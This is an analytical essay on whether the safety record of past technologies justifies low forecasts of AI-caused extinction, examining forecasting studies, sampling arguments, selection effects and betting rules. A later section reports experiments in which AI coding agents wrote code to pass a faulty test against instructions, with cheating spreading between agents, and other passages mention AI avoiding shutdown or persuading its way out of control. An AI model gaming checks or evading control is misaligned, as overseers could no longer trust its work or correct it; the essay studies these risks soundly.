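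Wesley agreed that it would take something extraordinary to disrupt humanity's course, but thought that machines that could outthink people the way people outthink chimpanzees would qualify. Wesley then wanted to discuss the machines rather than how long humanity had lasted. Blake responded that the world is too complex for theories of doom to come true as written. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" and argued that unforeseen events could be bad as well as good.

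Blake's other answers make the low forecast harder to understand. Blake doubted that existing safeguards were sufficient, didn't know whether people would invent better ones in time, and guessed that the result would be "haphazard and partially effective". Wesley couldn't see how this led to odds of about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was leaving room for many possibilities that nobody had thought of, and Blake said that might be fair. If so, the forecast depends on most of those possibilities being survivable. Humanity's long survival provides some support for that, but the kind of AI being debated did not exist during that time.

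The groups found one kind of evidence that both would take seriously. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, might find by 2030 that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If seven years passed without such a finding, the median concerned forecast of catastrophe would fall from 25% to about 23%. So the concerned group would find a clean safety record somewhat reassuring, provided it was AI's own record on a test that a dangerous system could fail.

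### The next thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of severe outcomes over a much longer period. These were extinction caused by AI, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and a collapse in well-being. They defined a collapse in well-being as the median country's self-reported life satisfaction falling below 4 out of 10, from about 5.7 at the time.

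| When AI causes a severe outcome | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

These figures are group medians, so the rows for separate periods may not add up to the last row. Over the full thousand years, the two groups' forecasts were surprisingly close. The skeptics gave AI a 30% chance of doing something terrible in that time, and a 7.6% chance of doing so within the lifetimes of many people alive today.

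As Rosenberg and colleagues say, the skeptics spread their probability more evenly over time than the concerned group does, but the periods have very different lengths. The skeptics' figures come to about 10% per century before 2100, 12% in the following century and 2.4% per century after that. They therefore rate the next two centuries as unusually dangerous, which fits badly with Blake's complaint about people who think they live at a special time.

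The organisers also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining what happens in the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, although three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Some participants didn't think this change would necessarily be bad. The groups gave probabilities of 88% and 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The skeptics expected centuries to pass between that point and the displacement of humans, because some important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems.

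It is therefore hard to cite the skeptics in support of the claim that the record shows AI is safe. They mainly concluded from history that large changes take a long time, but a slow change can still end badly. James, one of the skeptics, said that a question about the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century would have produced a substantially different view of the risk. Blake, who began the study with an estimate of about 0.2% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, put the chance of extinction by 2200 at 4%. Another skeptic, Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

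Events since 2023 have also weakened the skeptics' slow timetable more than any other part of their case, because AI has improved faster than superforecasters expected. Faster progress has little bearing on the skeptics' doubt that AI would develop dangerous goals, but it leaves less time for the human response they were counting on.

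## How explicit the appeals are about sample, threshold and statistics

The median skeptic in the 2023 debate put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%. Several skeptics cited history to support low figures, but their published arguments include no calculation of that number from past cases. Most of the economists and investors who appeal to the record give no number, and few explain how they chose their examples or how much harm would count as a failure.

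The appeals also list few technologies. *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen 2023), the Free Press reprint of the March essay, relies on the printing press, fossil fuels and fire. *Sam Altman's Ouster and the AI Safety Debate* (Cowen 2023), the November column, names only the printing press and electricity. Andreessen's essay for a16z names four technologies as examples of "every new technology that matters". Readers can't use that phrase as a rule for choosing cases without knowing which technologies Andreessen thinks matter.

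| Author or study | Technologies or fears named | How chosen | Threshold | Number for AI | Reason for carrying the result over to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen, March 2023 | Printing press, fossil fuels, fire | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Nobody can foresee what a radical technology will do |
| Cowen, November 2023 | Printing press, electricity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | AI is the latest of many technological challenges |
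| Andreessen | Electric lighting, cars, radio, the internet | Technologies that "matter" | Destruction of the world or society | Not stated | People own and control AI |
| Miron | Six forecasts, from nuclear war to the iPhone | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Forecasters overestimate harm and underestimate adaptation |
| Strain | Electricity, electronics, modern transportation, the internet | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | AI should improve welfare as they did |
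| Aiyar | Resource scarcity, nuclear winter, genetic engineering | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Human ingenuity and markets |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Mainly electricity | To illustrate slow diffusion | Not stated | Declined to give one | AI should spread as they did, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| Freitas-Groff | Inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction | From a timeline, by personal judgement | Extinction | 0.6% to 6.3% within 50 years | AI is another such invention |
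| Superforecasters, 2022 | No list | Not stated | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 0.38% by 2100 | Not stated |
| Skeptics, 2023 | Industrial Revolution, year 2000 bug and others | Not stated | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 0.12% by 2100 | The world usually changes slowly |

Cowen comes closest to naming extinction as a threshold when he jokingly imagines an early opponent of fire protesting, "You can kill people with fire! All of them!" Nobody is known to have made that objection, so it can't count as a failed prediction of extinction. In the November column, which the Bangkok Post (2023) also ran, Cowen accepts only that zero is "obviously not the right answer" to the question of how likely AI is to pose an existential risk.

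Andreessen asks people who fear AI what their testable hypothesis is and what would falsify it. Those are fair questions, but he doesn't answer them for his own claim about moral panics either. He doesn't say how many panics there have been, or what would count as one that proved right.

The two forecasting studies, by contrast, define their outcomes carefully and report probabilities to a fraction of a percent, but they don't derive those probabilities from a listed set of technologies. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that the tournament's forecasters weren't using quantitative models, especially when considering how badly things might go once powerful AI exists.

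Only Freitas-Groff both describes how to choose past technologies and calculates a number from them. Freitas-Groff gives that number far less weight than figures from animal extinctions or from known threats such as asteroids, partly because it depends heavily on the starting assumption.

### What the short lists exclude

Suppose that every technology on these lists counts as one safe case, with extinction as the threshold. The rule of succession, 1/(n + 2), and the 95% upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), then give these results:

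| Sample | Safe cases (n) | Rule of succession | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowen's column | 2 | 25% | 78% |
| Cowen's essay | 3 | 20% | 63% |
| Andreessen's essay | 4 | 17% | 53% |
| List by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar | 24 | 3.8% | 12% |

The safety records of electricity and computing rule out very little. If every major technology had a 50% chance of ending humanity, two in a row would still turn out harmless a quarter of the time. Nobody believes the danger is that high, but two examples aren't enough to rule it out. The 50% figure is an illustration, not an estimate of the risk from AI.

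The last row uses a well-known scholarly list of 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. The list is six times as long as Andreessen's, but even a sample of this size is compatible with a substantial risk. If each technology had carried a 10% chance of causing extinction, there would have been about an 8% chance that none of them caused it.

Many of the 24 technologies, such as writing, the water wheel and lean production (a method of running factories with little waste), also had no plausible way of killing everyone. The formulas give the same weight to these as to a technology that could have ended the world but didn't, so 24 is a generous count.

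### How many harmless cases a low forecast would need

We can also run the calculation backwards, starting from a forecast and asking how many harmless technologies it would take to justify it.

| Forecast | Cases needed by the rule of succession | Cases needed for the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3%, domain experts in 2022 | 32 | 99 |
| 1%, superforecasters assuming AGI by 2070 | 98 | 299 |
| 0.38%, superforecasters in 2022 | 262 | 787 |
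| 0.12%, skeptics in 2023 | 832 | 2,495 |

Seven of the 24 technologies on the scholarly list date from the twentieth century. At that rate, the list would take another 3,400 years to reach 262 technologies. Even the domain experts' median of 3%, which many people find alarming, is lower than the 3.8% that the rule of succession gives for the whole list.

The comparison is rough because the formulas concern the next technology and have no deadline, while the forecasts stop at 2100 and allow for the possibility that dangerous AI won't exist by then. The skeptics' forecast includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction. But these differences are too small to explain the gap between a handful of examples and 832.

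A different starting assumption can produce estimates this low from fewer cases. Haldane's alternative to Laplace's rule starts from a 50% chance that such technologies can never cause extinction, and gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2)² after n harmless cases. Reaching 0.38% then takes only 15 harmless cases, and reaching 0.12% takes 27. The list of 24 gives 0.15%, close to the skeptics' estimate.

This seems to rescue the appeal to the record, but the initial 50% does much of the work. If q is the starting probability that such technologies can never cause extinction, and the rest is spread evenly as in Laplace's rule, the estimate after n safe cases is

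(1 − q)/[(n + 2)(qn + 1)].

With 24 safe cases, a starting probability of 10% that technology is safe gives a risk estimate of 1.0%, and one of 90% gives 0.02%, a factor of 60 lower. Someone who starts at 90% needs a reason other than the 24 cases, because the starting probability is set before those cases are counted.

The spread of forecasts in the tournament supports the same conclusion. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the graph. Both groups had the same safety record of electricity and computing to draw on, so that record can't explain why these forecasts differed by a factor of at least 100.

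Researchers can estimate very small probabilities without hundreds of cases by also using data on smaller disasters. Astronomers, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, and they use the relation between size and frequency to estimate how often a huge one occurs. Freitas-Groff includes similar estimates for biological attacks, which imply that a terrorist attack has about a 1 in 90,000 chance of killing eight billion people, and a wartime attack about 1 in 11,000. But these figures depend on the assumption that the pattern among small attacks continues up to extinction. None of the appeals to electricity or the printing press includes this kind of extrapolation.

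Forecasts of 0.38% and 0.12% must therefore rest mostly on other reasons, mainly the difficulty of killing everyone, confidence that people would respond in time, and doubt that dangerous AI will arrive soon.

### Whether nuclear weapons belong in the sample

None of the lists of reassuring technologies includes nuclear weapons. Cowen writes that AI doesn't exceed other existential risks, including nuclear war, but he compares it to printing and electricity. Andreessen credits nuclear weapons with helping to end the Second World War and prevent a third world war, but leaves them out of his four examples. Miron does list a warning about nuclear weapons, but as a failed prediction.

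There is a reasonable case for leaving out nuclear weapons, because they have one main use and so aren't a general-purpose technology. The scholarly list of 24 omits them too. But the boundary isn't obvious, since nuclear power stations and bombs rely on the same physics, and the economist Vernon Ruttan, who studied how military spending shaped American technology, counted nuclear energy among six general-purpose technologies.

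If the threshold is extinction, adding nuclear weapons to the sample makes the record look slightly safer. They count as a twenty-fifth harmless case, which lowers the rule of succession's estimate of the risk from 3.8% to 3.7%. The estimate should not fall when the added technology has a history of narrow escapes.

The alternative is to count only technologies that experts seriously feared could end humanity. According to the survey in *On AI Doom*, only nuclear weapons qualify. With one safe case, the rule of succession gives a 33% chance that the next such technology causes a catastrophe, and the upper bound on that chance is 95%. A single case is weak evidence, but it does involve the relevant kind of danger. Excluding nuclear weapons as too dangerous would make the argument circular, because only technologies that already seemed safe would remain.

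### Technologies built on one another

The count also depends on whether related inventions are separate cases. The list of 24 contains at least five groups of three closely linked technologies:

- smelting, bronze and iron;
- the steam engine, railways and iron steamships;
- the internal combustion engine, cars and aircraft;
- the factory system, mass production and lean production;
- electricity, computers and the internet.

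Counting each group once reduces the list to 14 cases. The rule of succession then gives 6.3% instead of 3.8%, and the upper bound rises from 12% to 19%. For someone who relies only on electricity, computers and the internet, three cases become one, and the upper bound rises from 63% to 95%.

Treating electric lighting, computers and the internet as a single case probably goes too far, because each later invention brought new dangers. Computers produced the false missile warnings, and the internet let attackers reach computers on the other side of the world. But the inventions' good outcomes weren't independent either, so they should count as somewhere between one and three cases, and none of the writers discusses where in that range.

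Ruttan's six technologies, which include computers, the internet, aircraft and the space industry, are linked in another way. He chose them because American military spending had helped to develop them all. If military buyers insisted on reliable equipment, that may have made several of these technologies safer at once. This would be a reason to expect AI to be safe only if its buyers also insisted on reliability.

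### Whether the record of computing is complete

An author who lists computers as a harmless technology assumes that computing's safety record is complete, or at least that the dangerous period is over. That assumption is awkward in an argument about AI, because AI runs on computers. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) place AI "downstream" of the information technology revolution that began in the 1970s and 1980s. Andreessen goes further and calls AI "a computer program like any other".

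If Andreessen is right about that, an extinction caused by AI would also be caused by computing, so calling computing harmless assumes what he is trying to show. The record supports only the claim that computing has been harmless so far. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that the observation ended before the outcome was known. The usual example is a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends, and who should not be recorded as someone who will never die.

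One response is to remove the unfinished cases. Taking computers, the internet, biotechnology and nanotechnology off the list of 24 leaves 20, and the figures change only slightly, to 4.5% by the rule of succession and an upper bound of 14%. But removing computers and the internet from the usual three examples leaves only electricity.

The other response is to treat AI as something new and keep its record separate from that of earlier computing. Deming and colleagues offer some support for this by explaining that AI systems infer rules from patterns in data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions people wrote in advance. Separating the two keeps the record of ordinary software clean but makes it less relevant to AI. Andreessen has the same difficulty, since he describes AI both as a program like any other and as "probably beyond" electricity and microchips in importance.

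Using AI's own safety record avoids having to decide where computing ends, but that record is short. Freitas-Groff used incidents involving AI systems to estimate the chance that AI would kill eight billion people within 50 years, and got an average of about 0.07%, lower than even the skeptics' forecast. But Freitas-Groff calls the method "tenuous" and a poor fit, and the systems in those incidents were much weaker than the ones people fear.

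### One Industrial Revolution

The most direct complaint about sample size comes from a dispute over jobs. Steven Rattner had argued that the history of automation was reassuring for workers. In *Please God, no more about the Luddites*, the blogger Kevin Drum replied that there had been "precisely one (1) genuine Industrial Revolution" and that it turned out fine, and asked why anybody would think that "n=1 is predictive of every future revolution".

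Andreessen counts the same history differently from Drum. He writes that every major new technology has led to more jobs at higher wages, and he treats each wave of alarm about automation as a separate false alarm. Drum treats the mechanical loom and the pocket calculator as parts of a single event. One of Drum's readers objected that this lumps together everything from James Watt's steam engine to the internet. Another proposed adding farming, which would make AI the third great transformation. That would give two safe cases instead of one and lower the upper bound from 95% to 78%.

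On jobs, Drum's complaint is too strong. Economists can compare employment across many industries, countries and decades, so they have far more evidence than a single outcome. Rattner also relied on the familiar mechanism by which cheaper goods lead to new jobs. If that mechanism still works, there is reason to expect the next revolution to resemble the last, even if there have been few revolutions.

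Drum's complaint is stronger when applied to extinction. There is no equivalent series of cases from different industries, because humanity can't go partly extinct or recover from extinction. The only observation is that extinction hasn't happened, and dividing the Industrial Revolution into more inventions adds little evidence about whether it could.

Whether a technology "turned out fine" also depends on where the threshold is set. Several readers pointed out that the early factories brought generations of dangerous work, including child labour, before most people shared in the gains. If those generations count, the one case in Drum's sample might be a failure. Another reader asked how Drum could be so sure that AI would cause mass unemployment if it was unlike anything before. A small sample is a reason for uncertainty, so it also weakens the case for confident pessimism.

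### The record as a starting point

Most of these writers never claimed to be doing statistics, and it would be unreasonable to expect a confidence interval in a newspaper column. Their defenders can say that the examples only set a starting point. On this view, people have survived every earlier technology, so it makes sense to start by expecting to survive this one and then ask what is different about it.

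Some of the appeals aren't estimates of extinction risk. *John Cochrane on why regulation is the wrong tool for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes an AI-generated summary of an essay by the economist John Cochrane. According to the summary, Cochrane cites technologies from the printing press to the internet to show that attempts to predict and regulate their effects have often gone wrong. Supporting that claim requires evidence about regulators, and a count of disasters would add little.

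Starting with past cases also has good psychological support. Freitas-Groff cites a 1993 essay by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who argued that forecasts based on similar past cases (a reference class) are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts based on the details of the case at hand, if people use both methods equally well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects AI to destroy humanity, has complained that people use this advice to end an argument. Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should start the conversation.

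Someone who starts from the 3.8% from the list of 24, which is odds of 1 to 25, needs stronger further evidence to reach a very low forecast than to reach 12%, where the most worried quarter of the tournament's AI experts began. Moving down to 0.38% requires evidence that is about 10 times as likely if AI is safe as if it is deadly, and moving down to 0.12% requires evidence about 33 times as likely. Moving up to 12% requires evidence that is only about 3.4 times as likely if AI is deadly as if it is safe.

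People disagree about whether writers should state the result as a probability. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can track whose predictions about AI come true. Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers" and worry that policymakers will trust them more than they should. Both concerns are reasonable. A number shows how much someone disagrees with Hinton's 10–20%, but one calculated from two or four inventions would look far more exact than it is.

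An author can be explicit about the sample and the threshold without giving numbers. Cowen could say whether his judgement about electricity would also cover nuclear weapons, and Andreessen could say which panics he would accept as justified. Either answer would take one sentence and would let readers check the claim against cases the author didn't choose.

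## Whether a harmless record carries over to AI

If someone used a clear rule to list a hundred technologies and found that none had come close to ending humanity, that would be much better evidence than two or four examples, but AI might still be unlike the technologies on the list. Several objections apply however long the list is, and people who cite the record as evidence have answers to most of them.

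### The urn of inventions

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, but that doesn't show that the urn contains none.

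In his main example, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have caused a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In his optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and governments stop people from using electricity or glass at all. Electricity, the usual example of a harmless technology, would have been one of the ingredients of a bomb. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he could not have known how hard a bomb would be to make. Later research showed that it needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce.

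The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at policing and global cooperation. Bostrom defines devastation as something well short of extinction: at least the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. He thinks it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be confident it is false.

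The natural reply is that safe draws are still evidence. Suppose we think it equally likely that the urn has no black balls or that one ball in a hundred is black. In the second case, a hundred draws would all be safe about 37% of the time, so seeing this should lower our estimate of the chance that the urn has black balls from 50% to 27%. Seeing 500 safe draws should lower it to 0.7%. If the second possibility is instead that one ball in 10,000 is black, a hundred safe draws barely change the 50% estimate, but the next ball is very unlikely to be black anyway.

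Bostrom's argument is therefore strong against the claim that technology will never destroy civilisation, but weaker against the claim that the next major technology probably won't. An appeal to the record only needs to establish the second claim about AI.

Inventions come in a rough order, but both the argument and the reply rely on treating them as random draws. Nielsen (2024) says in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a deeper understanding of the world leads to more powerful technologies, which let individuals and small groups do more good and more harm. If so, wheels and looms are poor evidence about later inventions.

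Bostrom says the record is clean because "we have just been lucky", not because people were careful. His own notes show that experts disagree about whether this is true of nuclear weapons. One study he cites put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would avoid nuclear war below 50%, while the security scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller think the risk was always very low. He also accepts that an international treaty dealt successfully with damage to the ozone layer, so care explains part of the record, though luck may explain another part.

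### Betting everything on a good bet

Scott Alexander accepts that the record is good. In *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a 2023 post on Astral Codex Ten, he calls technology "a great bet" and says that a world with gasoline, refrigerants and medication is vastly better than one where nobody tried to invent them. But he argues that nobody should stake everything on a bet, even a great one, and that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means staking everything.

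*Kelly Bet on Everything* takes its name from the Kelly criterion, a rule for what share of their money a gambler should stake in a series of favourable bets. When a win pays the same amount as the stake, the right share is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. With a 55% chance of winning, the post recommends staking 10%.

Suppose a gambler starts with $1,000 and has a 60% chance of winning each round, so the rule says to stake 20%. After ten rounds, the results are:

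| Share staked each round | Average result | Median result | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,480 | $1,223 | 0% |
| 100% | $6,192 | $0 | 99.4% |

Staking everything gives the higher average only because of a 0.6% chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with $1,024,000. Almost everyone who plays this way ends with nothing, even though every bet was in their favour.

Alexander's readers raised several objections. One was that the rule suits only people for whom each doubling of wealth is worth the same. Kelly gave a different reason for using the logarithm of wealth, quoted in *The Kelly Criterion*: it adds up over repeated bets, whatever the money is worth to the gambler. Either way, the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if extinction counts as zero, the rule forbids any action with even a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it. One reader asked whether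 physicists should then have stopped looking for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. Hardly anyone would accept that, so people still have to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

Another reader argued that AI research is a million separate projects, so people can make small bets, see how they turn out, and then make larger ones. This is good advice as long as each project can do only a little harm. It fails if a later system could cause human extinction, because the success of earlier chatbots would be little evidence that the later system is safe.

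A third objection was that refusing to develop a technology is the real all-or-nothing bet. A refusal can do great harm, but people can usually reverse it later, whereas extinction is permanent. The objection is stronger if AI would prevent other disasters, as Cowen expects, because humanity might not survive the delay.

Alexander's argument explains why a 1% chance of extinction is much worse than a 1% chance of an ordinary loss. It doesn't help determine whether the chance of extinction from AI is 1% or one in a million. A record of survival has a particular weakness as evidence on that question.

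### A record that only survivors can keep

Nobody would be left to list a technology that killed everyone, or an alarm that correctly predicted extinction. A list of past technologies will therefore show no extinctions, whether those technologies were safe or very dangerous. This is a selection effect, in which the way people come to have evidence determines what it can show. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom calculate how far this effect can distort an estimate of risk.

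In their simplest model, P is the chance that a certain disaster happens in a given period and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. For their example, a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago, they suppose that P is 50% and Q is 10%. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth. The eruption happens on 500 of them, and people survive on 50 of those. People also survive on the 500 planets without an eruption. That leaves 550 inhabited planets, and the share with an eruption in their past is

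PQ/(1 − P + PQ) = 0.05/0.55 = 9.1%.

Survivors who took this share as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The size of the error depends on how likely people are to survive the disaster. With the true risk still at 50%, the same formula gives:

| Chance of surviving the disaster | Share of inhabited planets with the disaster in their past | Factor by which survivors underestimate the risk |
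|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 (no error) |
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 50.5 |
| 0% | 0% | No limit |

Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

The selection effect almost disappears for lesser catastrophes. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it, so its absence is real evidence. None of the 24 technologies on the scholarly list is known to have killed that many people within five years, so the upper bound of 12% per technology needs no correction at this threshold. The three-masted sailing ship probably came closest. Bostrom suggests that the European inventions that made ocean travel and conquest possible were a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. That destruction took far longer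 than five years, so the ship is not an exception.

Survivors can also observe near misses, such as the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980. But the absence of smaller disasters is reassuring about extinction only if they would probably come first. That is plausible if AI causes harm through accidents that gradually get larger, but much less plausible if a system behaves well until it can take control.

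There is also a good reply to the selection effect itself, which is that survival can still be evidence of safety. A prisoner who survives a firing squad could never have observed their own death, but they still have reason to suspect that the soldiers missed on purpose. Suppose that technology has a 50% chance of killing everyone on each of 1,000 planets, and no chance of doing so on another 1,000. On average, 500 inhabited planets remain in the first group and 1,000 in the second. Someone who knows only that they are alive should therefore think they are twice as likely to live on a safe planet as on a dangerous one.

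Survival is some evidence of safety if people can count their own existence as evidence, which philosophers dispute. It is fairly weak evidence here, raising the probability of living on a safe planet only from 50% to 67%.

Evidence from other planets can avoid the problem. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth, because cosmic rays had caused more energetic collisions here for 4.5 billion years without destroying it. Ćirković and colleagues object that nobody would be here if one of those collisions had destroyed the planet. Max Tegmark and Bostrom later used the ages of other planets instead. If such disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed relatively late. From this they calculated that a planet's chance of such a disaster is less than one in a billion per year.

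The outside evidence that electricity is safe comes from physics. Engineers understand what a current can do and know of no way for it to kill everyone, which is a much better reason to call electricity safe than its record. Nobody yet understands advanced AI that well. Ćirković and colleagues, who were mainly studying natural hazards, warn that we can generally learn little about man-made ones from deep history.

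### Tools and agents

An AI agent works towards a goal and chooses its own steps. A generator can fail, and people can misuse it, but it doesn't make plans. Critics of the safety-record argument often consider this the most important difference, and some of them are enthusiastic about every other technology.

*Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes long passages from *My techno-optimism* (2023), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In these passages, Buterin argues much as Andreessen and Miron do. He writes that the measurable good from technology "massively outshines the bad" and that even a decade of delay would do great harm. He adds that fears of overpopulation have been wrong since 1798 and led to forced sterilisation in India.

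Buterin then makes an exception for AI. According to FXStreet's *Vitalik Buterin* (2023), he contrasts it with inventions such as social media, contraception, aeroplanes, guns, the wheel and the printing press. He says AI is "a new type of mind" that might overtake human abilities and become the dominant species on the planet. Few things belong in that category, so the good record of other inventions is much less relevant to AI.

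To show why control might fail, Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old. He thinks an adult could probably talk the child into signing a document that set the adult free. He also expects societies that hand decisions to machines to outcompete those that insist on human control. He calls the extinction scenario speculative and says everyone should be wary of arguments with many steps.

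Nielsen finds this plausible but incomplete. Chess is very competitive and computers play it far better than any person, yet people still run the game and there is no sign of computers taking over the world championship. This shows that greater ability at a task doesn't by itself lead to control. But a chess computer only chooses moves, and nobody asks it to run a company or write its own successor. The example is most reassuring about AI systems with similarly narrow jobs.

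Buterin wants people to speed up defensive technologies in particular and to be unusually careful with AI. He also observes that one generation of technology tends to cause problems, such as smog, that the next one fixes. That pattern can continue only if people survive each problem long enough to fix it.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a similar position in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Import AI, 2025). Clark is a technological optimist who calls AI systems "creatures" and says people must see them as they are. Researchers can test how agents behave, but neither the word "creatures" nor Andreessen's comparison with a toaster is evidence.

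*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty, so a correct solution would fail. The agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. It could also cheat by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

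Agents running one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. When they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who saw the cheats went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

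Some results are more encouraging. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted a cheat, 82% still cheated after a warning. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

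These experiments provide no direct evidence about extinction. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. People also break rules more readily after seeing others get away with it, so the behaviour isn't unique to machines. But the result matters for any appeal to a record, because the model's record in one setting was a very poor guide to its behaviour in another. It was honest 93% of the time alone, but only 6% of the time in a team where a cheat had succeeded. If a record can fail to carry over from an AI model working alone to the same model in a team, assuming that electricity's record carries over to AI is even less safe.

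### What a claim of difference has to show

Defenders of the record can reply that every major technology looked unprecedented at first. Electricity sent invisible power through a wire and the atomic bomb let one aircraft destroy a city, and nothing before them had done either. One of Alexander's readers on Astral Codex Ten thought that opponents of nuclear power had probably rated its risks about as high as Alexander rates those of AI. On this view, people who treat AI as an exception to the record are trusting an instinct that has misled others before.

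This is a good answer to anyone who argues only that AI is new. It is less effective against Buterin, who, like Mowshowitz, names a specific difference and explains why it matters. But if people can keep control of agents that plan, AI might be new in many ways and still be as manageable as electricity.

Defenders can also fairly ask for evidence that the difference is dangerous. Vaid's experiments show that agents sometimes break explicit rules to get their work accepted, but not that they seek power or resist shutdown. A defender can accept these results without thinking extinction is likely.

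Another answer is that an event that has never happened should start with a low probability. People can imagine far more disasters than will ever occur, so most imagined disasters must be unlikely. Someone who starts with a 0.1% probability of extinction from AI would reach only about 9% after seeing evidence that is 100 times as likely if AI is deadly as if it is safe. Two people who start with different probabilities can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree greatly about the risk.

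But a very low estimate has to allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, roughly 500 times the original figure. A low starting probability is reasonable, but one in a million is hard to justify for a technology as poorly understood as advanced AI.

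### Who has to prove what

Nielsen, who is worried about AI, agrees that it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument for the danger. When Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they explained which materials could sustain a chain reaction and how that reaction would cause an explosion, rather than asking him to trust their intuition.

Nielsen gives three reasons why such an argument is harder to make about superintelligent AI. If people today can describe a way for AI to kill everyone, then finding it didn't require superhuman intelligence. A convincing argument would also lead people to prevent the disaster. And those who can think of a detailed method are wisely reluctant to publish it.

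These reasons explain why a detailed argument could be missing even if the danger were real. They are not evidence for the danger, since someone could give similar reasons for almost any imagined threat. They also don't explain a lack of evidence about how current systems behave, because researchers can collect that evidence without describing how to kill everyone.

Nielsen suspects that economists often find the danger unconvincing because they have little sense of how much destructive power may remain undiscovered in the physical world. He adds that physicists and chemists often have poor intuitions about economics. His suspicion about economists might explain why so many appeals to the record come from them, but it doesn't show which group is right about AI.

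Others would put the burden of proof on AI companies, just as drug makers must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. The choice depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If releasing a deadly AI would be 1,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one, release makes sense only when the chance that the AI is deadly is below about 0.1%. If it would be only ten times as bad, the limit is about 9%.

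People who emphasise the lives that AI could save will prefer a higher limit, and people who count all the future generations that extinction would prevent will prefer a lower one. The history of electricity can't settle this disagreement about values. A rule about the burden of proof only determines what to do when nobody has proved their case. Treating the lack of proof as a sign of safety would be the safe uncertainty fallacy.

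### A record that includes precautions

Earlier technologies have good safety records partly because people took precautions, such as adopting electrical codes. One of Alexander's readers on Astral Codex Ten made the same point about nuclear power, which people now consider safe partly because governments regulated it heavily and the industry grew slowly. Anyone who uses such a record to predict that AI will be safe also has to assume that people will take comparable precautions with AI.

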